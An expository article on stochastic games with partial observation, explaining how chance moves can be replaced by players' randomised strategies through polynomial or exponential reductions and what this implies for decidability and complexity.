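# Removing chance from stochastic games with partial observation: polynomial and exponential reductions

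## Stochastic games, what the players observe, and what a reduction must preserve

A stochastic game models a contest between two opposed players who move through a finite set of states in rounds, with chance deciding some of the steps. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. Computer scientists use it mostly to design systems that must keep working whatever their environment does. One player represents a controller and the other its environment, and a winning strategy for the controller is a correct program. Real controllers rarely observe everything, because their sensors have finite precision and other processes have private variables, so in many of these games a player sees only part of the state.

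Chance in the rules makes such games harder to analyse, but it can often be removed. The players may already randomise their own choices, and after a small change to the graph those choices can replace the chance in the rules. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) shows which kinds of game allow this. The reduction takes polynomial time when both players see the whole state and move at once, and exponential time when at least one of them sees only part of it. When both players see the whole state and take turns, chance cannot be removed without changing some other feature of the game.

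### The game

Formally, a game is a tuple G = ⟨S, A₁, A₂, δ, O₁, O₂⟩ with these parts:

- S is a finite set of states.
- A₁ and A₂ are the finite sets of actions of player 1 ("she") and player 2 ("he").
- δ is the transition function. For a state s and a pair of actions, δ(s, a₁, a₂) is a probability distribution over the next state, and all its probabilities are rational numbers.
- O₁ and O₂ are two partitions of S. Each block of O₁ is an observation: player 1 learns which block the current state lies in, and nothing finer. O₂ does the same for player 2.

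In every round, both players pick an action, the next state is drawn at random from δ, and each player receives an observation. The resulting infinite sequence of states and actions is called a play. Although both players act in every state, a state belongs to one player if only that player's action affects what happens next, and it is a chance state if neither player's action does.

The running example is a small game with a coin. Player 2 tosses the coin at one of two boxes, and player 1 then opens one of them. The coin lands in the box player 2 aimed at with probability 2/3 and in the other with probability 1/3.

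| State | Whose action counts | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s (coin in hand) | player 2 | aim left: u with probability 2/3, v with 1/3; aim right: u with 1/3, v with 2/3 |
| u (coin in left box) | player 1 | open left: g; open right: t |
| v (coin in right box) | player 1 | open left: t; open right: g |
| g (she has the coin), t (empty box) | nobody | play stays there |

Player 1 wants to reach g. If the boxes are glass, every block of O₁ holds a single state, so she wins every time. If they are opaque, u and v lie in one block, so she has to guess. Always opening the left box wins only 1/3 of the time against an opponent who aims right, and always opening the right box is no better. If she picks either box with equal probability, she wins with probability 1/2 wherever he aims. She cannot improve on that, because he can aim left or right with equal probability, which makes the coin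 equally likely to be in either box.

### Six classes

These games differ in two independent features, observation and interaction, and both appear in the example. A game has full observation if both players always see the exact state, one-sided observation if at least one player does, and two-sided partial observation if neither is guaranteed to. In a turn-based game, every state belongs to one player (or to chance), while in a simultaneous-move game, both players' actions may affect play in the same state. In the literature, full observation is called "complete" and simultaneous moves are called "concurrent".

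Combining three kinds of observation with two kinds of interaction gives six classes of games. The more general classes include the more restricted ones, because their definitions don't require a player to lack information or both players' actions to matter. Full-observation games are a subclass of one-sided games, which are a subclass of two-sided games, and at each level of observation turn-based games are a subclass of simultaneous-move games. All these inclusions are strict. The coin game with glass boxes therefore belongs to all six classes. With opaque boxes it is no longer a full-observation game, but it is one-sided and turn-based, and therefore also two-sided. Full-observation simultaneous-move games and one-sided turn-based games overlap, but neither class contains the other.

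In a simultaneous-move version of the coin game, he aims and she chooses a box at the same time, and play goes straight to g with probability 2/3 if their choices match and 1/3 if they differ. Nothing is hidden from either player now, but she must still choose without knowing his choice, as she did with the opaque boxes, and the best she can guarantee is still 1/2. Chatterjee and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in one direction. In polynomial time, they turn any one-sided or two-sided simultaneous-move game into a turn-based game of the same observation class by having one player move first and hiding that move from the other.

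If player 2 has only one action, the game is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker with a limited view plays against chance. With a full view, it is an ordinary Markov decision process. The coin game becomes a POMDP if player 2 must always aim left, and player 1 then opens the left box and wins with probability 2/3. POMDPs are a special case of one-sided turn-based games, so any problem that is undecidable for POMDPs is also undecidable for those games.

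### Chance in the rules and chance in the strategies

A strategy for player 1 is a function from her record of the play so far to what she does next. The record contains the observations she received and the actions she took, and a strategy must treat two histories alike if they produce the same record. A pure strategy returns an action, while a randomised strategy returns a probability distribution from which she draws an action.

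These games therefore have two sources of randomness, the transition function and the players' strategies. The rules fix the transition probabilities, and neither player can refuse them. A player sets the probabilities in her own strategy, can change them with every observation, and can play a pure strategy instead. A reduction that replaces random transitions with randomised strategies must ensure that a player gains nothing by refusing to randomise. Doyen, in a talk also titled *Randomness for Free*, states the condition as each player being able to force the original game's probabilities by mixing evenly, whatever the other does.

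Replacing chance in this way can work only where randomised strategies can achieve something that pure ones cannot. In the coin game, randomising raises player 1's guarantee from 1/3 to 1/2. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) gives a starker example with no chance moves, which *Randomness for Free* repeats.

The game has six states, s₁, s₂, s₂′, s₃, s₃′ and s₄, and player 1 wants to reach s₄. From s₁, player 2 sends play to s₂ or s₂′. Player 1 cannot tell these two states apart and must pick a₁ or a₂. The right action is a₂ in s₂ and a₁ in s₂′. The right action takes play to s₄ through one of the states s₃ and s₃′, and the wrong action takes it through the other and back for another attempt. Player 1 cannot tell s₃ from s₃′ either, but player 2 sees everything.

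Suppose she uses a pure strategy. Her next action then depends only on her record, which doesn't show whether he chose s₂ or s₂′ until after she has acted. So he can work out her action before he moves, and choose s₂ if she is about to play a₁ or s₂′ if she is about to play a₂. She is wrong every time, and play never reaches s₄. Chatterjee and colleagues show that he only needs a strategy that counts the rounds to counter any pure strategy that fails to win.

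If she now chooses between a₁ and a₂ with equal probability at each attempt, every attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, whatever he does. The probability that she has not succeeded after k attempts is 2^−k, which tends to 0, so she reaches s₄ with probability 1. An infinite run of wrong guesses is still possible, but it has probability 0.

Mixing therefore raises the probability of reaching s₄ that player 1 can guarantee from 0 to 1, even though the rules of the game involve no chance. Player 2 has no pure strategy that is certain to keep her away from s₄, so neither player can win with certainty.

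In the model of Chatterjee and colleagues, a player who chooses her action at random sees which action was drawn. *A Survey of Partial-Observation Stochastic Parity Games*, by Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, also covers strategies where she does not see the draw. The difference matters because in one-sided games a player can reach some targets with probability 1 only if she can see and remember her own random choices.

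### Objectives and ways of winning

Reaching a state is the simplest objective. Systems that run forever call for others, and the literature on these games works with a short standard list:

- Reachability: play visits a target state at least once. Its mirror image is safety: play never leaves a given set of states.
- Büchi: play visits the target set infinitely often.
- coBüchi: from some point on, play stays inside the target set for good.
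- Parity: every state carries a whole number, and player 1 wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

The other objectives can all be expressed as parity objectives. A Büchi objective is a parity objective in which target states carry 0 and all others carry 1. For coBüchi, target states carry 2 and all others carry 1, so if a play is outside the target infinitely often, the smallest recurring number is 1, which is odd. A reachability objective becomes a Büchi objective once the target states are made permanent, as g is in the coin game. More generally, parity objectives can express every ω-regular objective, the class engineers usually use to specify what a system should do over an infinite run.

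Once both players have fixed their strategies, the probability of meeting an objective φ is a definite number. Write Pr(σ, π) for this probability when player 1 uses σ and player 2 uses π from state s. The value of the game at s is

val(s) = sup over σ of ( inf over π of Pr(σ, π) ).

Each of her strategies has a worst case, given everything he can do against it, and the value is the supremum of these worst cases. It is a supremum rather than a maximum because she may be able to get as close as she likes to the value without any one strategy reaching it.

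A strategy is almost-sure winning if it meets the objective with probability 1 against every strategy of player 2, and positive winning if the probability is always above 0. Mixing evenly is almost-sure winning in the six-state game but only positive winning in the coin game with opaque boxes. Sure winning is stricter than almost-sure winning and requires every play that the strategy allows to satisfy the objective. Limit-sure winning is slightly weaker than almost-sure winning and requires that, for every ε > 0, player 1 has some strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − ε. This means that the value is 1, whereas almost-sure winning also requires a strategy that attains that value.

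The difference between almost-sure and limit-sure winning can determine whether a problem is decidable. For a POMDP with a reachability objective, the survey by Chatterjee and colleagues lists almost-sure winning as solvable in exponential time and limit-sure winning as undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle it in every case.

### What a reduction must preserve

A reduction takes a game G with an objective φ and constructs another game G′ with an objective φ′. All the reductions in *Randomness for Free* keep the old states and add new ones between them. A play of G′ satisfies φ′ if deleting the new states leaves a sequence of states that satisfies φ. A parity objective with d different numbers remains a parity objective with d numbers, so Büchi objectives remain Büchi and coBüchi objectives remain coBüchi.

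For G′ to be a fair substitute for G, player 1 should be able to guarantee exactly what she can guarantee in G. Preserving the value is necessary but not sufficient, as the POMDP example shows. A reduction could keep the value at 1 but turn a game in which she attains probability 1 into one in which she can only get arbitrarily close to it, which would give the wrong answer to questions about almost-sure winning.

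Chatterjee and colleagues therefore ask for more. A reduction is threshold-preserving if, for every original state s and every number η, two equivalences hold:

- she has a strategy in G that guarantees φ from s with probability at least η exactly when she has one in G′ that does so for φ′;
- the same is true with "more than η" in place of "at least η".

Almost-sure winning means winning with probability at least η for η = 1, and positive winning means winning with probability more than η for η = 0. If the same thresholds are attainable in both games, the games also have the same value, because the value is the supremum of the attainable thresholds. In the opaque coin game, "at least 1/2" is attainable but "more than 1/2" is not, and any threshold-preserving rewriting of that game must reproduce both facts.

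The equivalences quantify over strategies that depend only on what each player observes, and this causes most of the difficulty. A construction can get every probability right and still fail because its new states let a player infer something she could not infer in the original game.

### Separating choice from chance

In the general model, a single transition combines the players' choices with a random draw whose odds depend on those choices. All the reductions that remove chance begin by separating the two, and this step works for every class of game.

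The construction keeps every state s of the original game and adds a new state (s, a₁, a₂) for each state s and pair of actions a₁, a₂. When the players choose a₁ and a₂ in s, the game moves with certainty to (s, a₁, a₂). From there, the next state is random, with the probabilities δ(s, a₁, a₂) of the original game, regardless of what the players do. Play therefore alternates between the players' choices and random transitions.

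Two details keep the new game in the same class as the old one. First, if s belongs to player 2, then player 1's action there has no effect, and the new state records a fixed dummy action in its place so that s still belongs to player 2. Second, a player who sees every state in the old game also sees every state in the new one, while a player with a partial view gets the same observation in (s, a₁, a₂) as in s, so the added state reveals nothing about what the opponent just did. Counting steps reveals nothing either, because every round of the old game takes exactly two steps in the new one.

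In the coin game, aiming left now leads with certainty to a new state, "aimed left", from which chance moves to u with probability 2/3 and to v with probability 1/3. The construction adds 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states to the original five. The dummy rule leaves ten of these in use, and most of the ten are idle, such as the two after the game is won. For a parity objective, each new state can have the same number as the state it came from, so the smallest recurring number does not change.

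Strategies translate directly in both directions, so the step is threshold-preserving. It adds |S| × |A₁| × |A₂| states and takes polynomial time. A reduction can then replace each isolated chance state with a gadget, a group of states and moves that yields the same odds when either player mixes evenly. The size of the gadgets depends on the class of game. With full observation and simultaneous moves, they are polynomial in size. With partial observation, the published construction splits every chance move into n equally likely outcomes, where n is the common denominator of all the probabilities in the game and can be exponentially large.

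### How large a game is

Exponential growth here is measured in the size m of a game, which is the length of its description. The description explicitly lists the states, observations, actions and transitions, and writes the probabilities as fractions in binary. A chance move with probability 1/1,000,000 needs only about twenty binary digits for its denominator, but a gadget with one action for every millionth has a million actions. Any construction that lists the n outcomes one by one can therefore grow exponentially in m even when the graph is small.

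Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with m. The table lists the classes that matter for these games, each with a problem about games with chance moves from the survey by Chatterjee and colleagues. In the table's one-sided case, player 1 has the partial view.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | solvable in time polynomial in m | full observation, turn-based: can she reach a target with probability 1? |
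| NP ∩ coNP | "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs that one can check in polynomial time | full observation, turn-based: can she reach it with probability at least 3/4? |
| PSPACE | solvable with polynomial memory | a POMDP whose player sees nothing at all: can she reach it with probability 1? |
| EXPTIME | solvable in time 2^p(m) for some polynomial p | one-sided: can she reach it with probability 1? |
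| 2EXPTIME | solvable in time 2^(2^p(m)) | two-sided, and she sees her own actions: can she reach it with probability 1? |
| Undecidable | no algorithm gives the right answer on every input | any partial observation: can she reach it with probability at least 3/4? |

Each class of decidable problems contains the ones above it. The examples for PSPACE, EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME are complete for their classes, meaning each is as hard as any problem in its class.

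The NP ∩ coNP row needs an update, because no polynomial-time algorithm for the problem was known when the survey was written. Finding the values of such a game amounts to finding a fixed point, a list of numbers (one per state) that does not change when one recomputes each number from those of the neighbouring states. In October 2026, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gave a way to find such fixed points in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Soleymani and Farina noted that a polynomial-time method would make full-observation turn-based games, including those with parity objectives, solvable in polynomial time as well. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026), which appeared a month later, proves a lemma that provides such a method, so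 the two results together place the problem in P.

### What a reduction says about algorithms and about hardness

With a threshold-preserving reduction from games with chance to deterministic games, one can solve a game with chance by rewriting it and running an algorithm for deterministic games on the result. The running time depends on the size of the rewritten game.

Suppose an algorithm solves deterministic games of size N in 2^N steps. To solve a game with chance, we first reduce it from size m to a deterministic game of size N. If the reduction is polynomial, say N = m², the total is about 2^(m²) steps. This is worse than 2^m but still a single exponential, so the problem stays in EXPTIME. If the reduction is exponential, say N = 2^m, the total is 2^(2^m) steps, a double exponential. For m = 10, the totals are 2^100, roughly 10^30, and 2^1024, roughly 10^308. If the algorithm instead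 took polynomial time, say N³ steps, the exponential reduction would give a total of 2^(3m) steps, a single exponential.

These upper bounds come from removing chance and then solving the resulting game, and a more direct algorithm may be faster. For example, for one-sided reachability with probability 1, the exponential reduction followed by an exponential-time algorithm gives a doubly exponential bound, but the survey lists the problem with chance moves left in as EXPTIME-complete.

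Hardness transfers in the other direction, from games with chance to deterministic games. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time. If games with chance are EXPTIME-hard and a polynomial reduction turns them into deterministic games, then the deterministic games are EXPTIME-hard too, because the two reductions can be chained. The same holds for PSPACE and 2EXPTIME. Hardness for deterministic games passes to games with chance without any construction, because deterministic games are a special case. EXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. For PSPACE-hard problems that is only a conjecture, and even P versus NP was still open in October 2026, as Fortnow (2026) remarked in *Open No More*.

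An exponential reduction does not transfer EXPTIME-hardness. In exponential time, the reduction could solve the original EXPTIME problem and then output one of two tiny fixed games, one that player 1 wins and one that she loses. Such reductions exist into every class of games, however easy, so they prove nothing about how hard the class is. 2EXPTIME-hardness transfers only in a weaker form. If the games with chance are 2EXPTIME-hard, the deterministic ones cannot be solvable in polynomial time, since that would solve the originals in single exponential time. Hardness transfers in full if its proof uses only games with simple probabilities, such as fair coin flips, because the published reduction is polynomial on those games.

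An exponential reduction transfers undecidability as well as a fast one does, because the argument requires only that the reduction finishes and preserves the answer. If there were an algorithm for the deterministic games, one could decide any game with chance by running the reduction and applying the algorithm to the result. So if the original problem is undecidable, no such algorithm can exist.

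Chatterjee and colleagues used the exponential reduction to show that two questions are undecidable for one-sided turn-based games without chance: whether player 1 has an almost-sure winning strategy for a coBüchi objective, and whether she has a positive winning strategy for a Büchi objective. Both questions are undecidable for POMDPs, which are one-sided turn-based games with chance. This follows from the 2008 proof by Baier, Bertrand and Größer that certain questions about probabilistic automata are undecidable. The reduction turns POMDPs into one-sided turn-based games without chance, so the undecidability carries over. This settled a question that Chatterjee and colleagues had left open in the 2007 paper, whether almost-sure winning for coBüchi objectives was solvable in exponential time. In the games without chance, the two questions are undecidable only because player 1 may randomise.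 If she has to use pure strategies, deciding whether she wins is EXPTIME-complete, even for parity objectives.

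## Full observation and simultaneous moves: chance removed in polynomial time

After the separation step, every random draw happens in a state of its own, where neither player's action matters. The reduction replaces each draw with simultaneous choices by the players. Suppose a chance state s\* leads to s₁ or s₂ with probability 1/2 each. In the new game, both players pick one of two actions at s\* at the same time, and play moves to s₁ if their choices match and to s₂ if they differ. If either player picks by tossing a fair coin, the choices match with probability 1/2 whatever the other does, so each player can force the original odds alone.

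Etessami and Yannakakis (2008) prove in *Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games* that this substitution leaves the value unchanged, and they credit the idea to Chatterjee. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the substitution also preserves every threshold, and they generalise it from two outcomes to n.

### A table for n equally likely outcomes

Let the chance state have n successors s₀, …, sₙ₋₁, each with probability 1/n. Both players now have n actions, numbered from 0 to n − 1. If she picks i and he picks j, play moves to the successor numbered (i + j) mod n, the remainder when n divides i + j. For n = 4 this gives:

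| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i = 0 | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| i = 1 | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₀ |
| i = 2 | s₂ | s₃ | s₀ | s₁ |
| i = 3 | s₃ | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |

Every successor appears exactly once in each row and once in each column. Suppose she picks each row with probability 1/4 and he picks column j with some probability yⱼ. Whichever column he picks, exactly one of her four rows leads to a given successor sₖ, so

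Pr(sₖ) = y₀/4 + y₁/4 + y₂/4 + y₃/4 = 1/4.

The calculation requires that he doesn't know her row when he picks his column. If he saw it first, he could choose whichever successor he liked.

For unequal probabilities, a successor can appear several times in the list. In the simultaneous-move coin game, player 1 gets the coin with probability 2/3 if the two choices match. The list for that draw is g, g, t, with n = 3:

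| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i = 0 | g | g | t |
| i = 1 | g | t | g |
| i = 2 | t | g | g |

If she mixes evenly, she gets the coin with probability 2/3. If she always played the first row instead, he could play the last column and she would never get it.

### Why the thresholds stay the same

Let G be a game with a single chance state s\*, and let G′ be the same game with s\* replaced by the table. If a game has several chance states, we can replace them one at a time.

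Suppose first that player 1 has a strategy σ in G that guarantees φ with probability at least η. In G′, she follows σ everywhere except at s\*, where she chooses uniformly among her actions. Against any strategy π′ of player 2, each successor of s\* then has probability 1/n, so play develops exactly as it would in G against a strategy that copies π′ elsewhere. Her new strategy therefore guarantees φ with probability at least η in G′.

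Now suppose player 1 has a strategy σ′ in G′ that guarantees at least η, and let σ copy it in G everywhere except at s\*. If player 2 had a strategy π that held σ below η in G, he could follow π in G′ and choose uniformly at random at s\*. Each successor would again have probability 1/n, whatever σ′ did there, so he would hold σ′ below η in G′ too. This contradicts the assumption, so σ guarantees at least η in G. The same two arguments work with "more than η" in place of "at least η".

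In G′, the players see which pair of actions led to the successor, and their later choices may depend on it. G has no such pair, but a player can simulate one. He privately draws his own action j from the distribution he would have used in G′, and when he sees the successor sₖ, he takes his opponent's action to be (k − j) mod n. If the opponent chooses his actions uniformly at random in G′, the simulated pair has the same distribution as the real one, so seeing the real pair gives the player no advantage.

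The proof works for any φ, so it covers parity objectives and all the special cases. It also shows why each player must be able to enforce the probabilities. Player 1's mixing ensures that she does no worse in G′ than in G, and player 2's mixing ensures that player 1 does no better.

### From arbitrary probabilities to fair coins

A table for denominator n has n² cells, so a move with probability 1/1,000,000 would need a trillion cells. The reduction avoids such tables by first breaking each draw into fair coin tosses. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute this step to a 1996 paper by Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson, and Etessami and Yannakakis describe it in detail.

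Suppose a chance state u leads to v₁ with probability p/q and to v₂ otherwise. Write q in binary with k digits, and add zeros in front of p until it has k digits too. The new game then does the following:

1. It tosses k fair coins and reads the results as a binary number x between 0 and 2^k − 1.
2. If x < p, play moves to v₁. If p ≤ x < q, it moves to v₂.
3. If x ≥ q, play returns to u and the tosses start again.

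All values of x are equally likely, so an attempt that produces a result leads to v₁ with probability p/q. Because the first digit of q is 1, q is at least half of 2^k, and an attempt fails with probability at most 1/2.

For odds of 1/3 and 2/3, we have p = 1, q = 3 and k = 2. Two tosses have four equally likely results:

| Tosses | x | Next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0 | v₁ |
| 01 | 1 | v₂ |
| 10 | 2 | v₂ |
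| 11 | 3 | start again |

The procedure restarts with probability 1/4, so the total probability of v₁ is 1/4 + (1/4)² + (1/4)³ + … = 1/3, as required. If E is the expected number of tosses, then E = 2 + E/4, because the first two tosses always happen and the procedure then restarts with probability 1/4. So E = 8/3.

The construction needs at most 2k coin states, rather than the roughly 2^k it would need with one for every possible sequence of tosses, because most sequences settle the result early. After each toss, the construction compares the digits so far with the first digits of p and q. If they are smaller than those of p, play moves to v₁. If they lie strictly between the two, it moves to v₂, and if they are larger than those of q, it starts again. The result is still open only if the digits so far agree with those of p or with those of q. A state therefore has to record only the number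 of tosses and which of the two numbers the digits agree with. For r outcomes instead of two, the bound is rk. The move with probability 1/1,000,000 needs 20 digits, so at most 40 coin states replace the table with a trillion cells. Each coin state then becomes a two-by-two matching game.

The restarts make the length of a draw random. With full observation this does no harm, because both players always know which state they are in and the objective ignores the added states. If a player can't see the state, she can infer it from a long delay, and the construction fails. A play could also restart forever, but either player can make the probability of this 0 by choosing actions uniformly at random, so it doesn't matter which player wins such a play.

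### Jointly controlled lotteries

Game theorists used this device long before anyone used it to remove chance from stochastic games. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated games in which one player knows something the other does not. Players in such games may want to choose at random among several plans, but they have no outside lottery to rely on and no reason to let either player toss the coin. They can instead each name a bit at the same time and let the plan depend on whether the bits match. This is called a jointly controlled lottery, and neither player can bias it. In a zero-sum game the players have no common plan to choose, and each picks each bit with equal probability only to stop the other from biasing the result.

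The matching game needs players who can randomise evenly. Solan, Solan and Solan (2020), in *Jointly controlled lotteries with biased coins*, studied what two players can do if their coins are biased in known ways. Suppose both coins land heads with probability 2/3. Each round receives a score that depends on what the two players show:

| | He shows heads | He shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She shows heads | −1 | +2 |
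| She shows tails | +2 | −4 |

If she tosses her coin honestly and he always shows heads, the average score is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0. If he always shows tails, it is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × (−4) = 0. A cheat therefore can't push the running total up or down on average. The players stop once the sum of the squared scores reaches a fixed bound. If the bound is large, the scaled total is close to normally distributed, even if one of them cheats. They can then draw lots with any odds, to within any chosen error, by dividing the number line into intervals with the right probabilities and checking which interval contains the scaled total.

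Solan and colleagues give a second procedure that produces the odds exactly. A player who cheats can keep it from ever ending, but then the record can be used to identify them, and no outcome becomes more likely than it should be. They apply the procedure to quitting games, in which any player can end the game at any stage. If at least two players have two or more ways to continue, then for every ε > 0 the players have strategies from which none of them can gain more than ε by deviating.

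Players in a stochastic game may choose any probabilities they like, so the reduction does not need biased coins.

### Games without chance can have irrational values

The separation step takes polynomial time, and replacing each draw it isolates adds at most rk states, so removing chance makes a game only polynomially larger. But the resulting deterministic games are still hard, and even a very small one can have an irrational value.

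Oliu-Barton (2023), in *Absorbing games with irrational values*, found an example in which each player has three actions. His game has payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, and halving them turns it into a reachability game. In its one decision state, both players choose a number from 1 to 3:

| | He picks 1 | He picks 2 | He picks 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She picks 1 | toss | toss | she wins |
| She picks 2 | toss | she wins | repeat |
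| She picks 3 | she wins | repeat | toss |

"Toss" means that a fair coin decides whether she wins. A two-by-two matching game can replace the coin, which gives a game with four states (the decision state, the toss, a win and a loss) and no random transitions.

Suppose she picks her three actions with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ in every round. Her probability of winning against each of his constant choices is:

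- x₁/2 + x₂/2 + x₃ if he always picks 1;
- (x₁/2 + x₂) / (x₁ + x₂) if he always picks 2;
- (x₁ + x₃/2) / (x₁ + x₃) if he always picks 3.

The fractions come from the repeats, since only rounds that end the game count. She does best by making all three winning probabilities equal. This requires x₁ ≈ 0.325, x₂ ≈ 0.245 and x₃ ≈ 0.430, and she then wins with probability about 0.715. The table is symmetric, so he can hold her to this same value, w, by choosing his actions with the same probabilities. Oliu-Barton shows that z = 2w solves z³ − 5z² + 10z − 7 = 0. A rational solution would have to be a whole number that divides 7, and none of 1, −1, 7 and −7 works, so z is irrational and therefore w is too.

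Oliu-Barton conjectured that games with one decision state can have any algebraic number as their value, and Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) proved this in *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers*. An algebraic number is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, and its degree is the lowest degree such a polynomial can have. For a real algebraic number of degree m, they construct a game with that value, m actions per player, and rational payoffs and probabilities.

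In a full-observation turn-based game with rational probabilities, the value of reaching a target is always rational. Both players have optimal strategies that are pure and depend only on the current state. Fixing these strategies leaves a Markov chain, a process with chance moves and no choices, and its probabilities of reaching the target solve a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. So no turn-based game of this kind can have the same value as the four-state game, and no value-preserving reduction from simultaneous-move games to turn-based stochastic games with rational probabilities can exist, regardless of running time. A reduction in the other direction does exist, because the table also removes chance from turn-based games, though it makes them simultaneous.

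### How hard the games are

Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2014) report in *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* that, for these games, one can decide in quadratic time whether player 1 can reach a target with probability 1, and in linear time whether she can reach it with positive probability. The algorithms depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

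Comparing the value with a given number is much harder. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that it is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether the square roots of given whole numbers add up to at least a given whole number. Nobody knows whether it is always enough to compute the roots to polynomially many digits and add them, or even whether the problem is in NP. Its connection with games is easiest to see in *The Complexity of Ergodic Mean-payoff Games*, where Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2014) use long-run average payoffs. They build a game with value √b for each whole number b, then add a starting state that leads to each of several such games with equal probability, so the value of that state is the average of the square roots.

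In November 2026, Asadi and Chatterjee strengthened the lower bound in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*. They start from a problem called PosSLP, which asks whether the last number computed by a list of instructions is positive. The list starts with 0 and 1, and each later instruction adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. Repeated squaring can make the numbers exponentially long, so writing them out can take exponential time.

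To encode such a calculation in a game, Asadi and Chatterjee measure each state by its centred value, 2 × value − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. Swapping the players' roles changes its sign, and a fair coin between two states averages their centred values. For multiplication, they use a state in which both players have two actions. If two earlier states have centred values x and y, the new state gives player 1 these probabilities of winning:

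| | His action 1 | His action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her action 1 | 3/4 + (x − y)/8 | 1/4 + (x + y)/8 |
| Her action 2 | 1/4 − (x + y)/8 | 3/4 − (x − y)/8 |

If she plays action 1 with probability 1/2 + y/4, she wins with probability 1/2 + xy/16 whatever he does. He can hold her to that probability by playing his action 1 with probability 1/2 − x/4. The centred value of the new state is therefore xy/8, which is the product of x and y up to a constant factor. The integers can be huge, so the construction represents each one as the ratio of two centred values. The last integer is positive exactly when a certain state has value at least 1/2.

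The last step of the proof applies the reduction from this section. All probabilities in the construction are multiples of 1/4, so matching games can replace the chance moves without any restarts. The problem is therefore PosSLP-hard even for deterministic games in which each player has only two actions and every play ends in a win or a loss.

This also limits weaker reductions to turn-based games, which preserve only the answer to "is the value at least 1/2?" and not the value itself. Irrational values do not rule out such a reduction. But this question is in P for turn-based stochastic games, by the results of Soleymani and Farina and of Lu and colleagues, so a polynomial-time reduction would put PosSLP in P as well.

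Asadi and Chatterjee prove an upper bound by placing the problem in ∃ℝ ∩ co-∃ℝ. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Both "the value is at least α" and "the value is below α" can be expressed this way. ∃ℝ is contained in PSPACE, the earlier bound for long-run average payoffs. For reachability, only membership in co-∃ℝ was known.

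Approximating the value avoids numbers that lie extremely close to the threshold, but a natural approach is to guess a good strategy and check it, which is difficult because good strategies can involve very small probabilities. *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) describes a standard example without chance. Player 1 hides behind a rock and wants to run home dry, while player 2 has a single snowball. In each round she hides or runs, and he waits or throws. If she runs with probability ε in every round, a throw hits her with probability at most ε, so she gets home dry with probability at least 1 − ε. The value is 1, but no strategy attains it, because if she never runs, he never throws and she never gets home, and if she runs with positive probability in some round, he can wait until the first such round and throw.

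In larger games, the probabilities may have to be doubly exponentially small, so writing one out takes exponentially many digits. A 2004 paper claimed that approximation is in NP ∩ coNP, but Etessami and Yannakakis found that the proof treated a quantity as constant when it grows without bound. In 2013, Søren Frederiksen and Peter Bro Miltersen found a compact notation for the strategies, but checking a guess still required an oracle for NP problems.

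Asadi and Chatterjee removed the oracle in their November 2026 paper. They write each probability as a sum of a few powers of two, added or subtracted, with the exponents in binary. A number such as 1/2 − 2^(−2^n) then has a short representation, and adding, multiplying and comparing such numbers exactly takes polynomial time. Along with the strategies, they guess upper and lower bounds on the value at every state, and a single round of calculation confirms that these are correct. This puts approximation in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions are checkable in polynomial time. Deciding whether the value is at least α + ε or at most α − ε, when one of the two is guaranteed to hold, is in NP ∩ coNP. Both results extend to parity objectives.

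Approximation is at least as hard as solving turn-based stochastic games. Those games are now known to be in P, so this lower bound is no longer a reason to doubt that a polynomial-time approximation algorithm exists.

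## Full observation and alternating moves: chance cannot be removed without changing the value

Matching games cannot simulate chance when the players take turns and see everything, because the player who chooses second can pick the successor. No other gadget can do so without changing the value, because every state in a turn-based game with full observation and no chance has value 0 or 1, while a fair coin toss between a win and a loss has value 1/2. A reduction can still replace chance with another feature, such as simultaneous moves or moves hidden from one player. It can also preserve the answer to a particular question instead of the value.

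### Why every value is 0 or 1

For reachability, the values can be found by a procedure that starts by colouring the target states. It then repeatedly colours any state of player 1 with at least one move to a coloured state, and any state of player 2 whose moves all lead to coloured states. When no further state qualifies, player 1 can force play from every coloured state to the target by always moving to a state coloured earlier. From an uncoloured state, player 2 can avoid the target forever, because each of his uncoloured states has a move to an uncoloured state and all moves from player 1's uncoloured states lead to uncoloured states. The coloured states therefore have value 1 and the rest have value 0.

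Donald Martin proved in 1975 that in every deterministic turn-based game with full observation and a Borel objective, one of the players has a pure strategy that wins every play. Borel objectives include all ω-regular objectives. Because the strategy wins every play, the other player cannot do better by randomising, and the value is either 0 or 1. The theorem also covers infinite graphs, so a reduction cannot produce a value of 1/2 by running longer or building a larger game.

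*A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) restates the standard theorem that, for parity objectives on finite graphs, both players have pure and memoryless optimal strategies, with or without chance. A player using such a strategy makes the same move whenever play returns to a given state. Without chance, two such strategies, one for each player, produce exactly one play, which player 1 either wins or loses.

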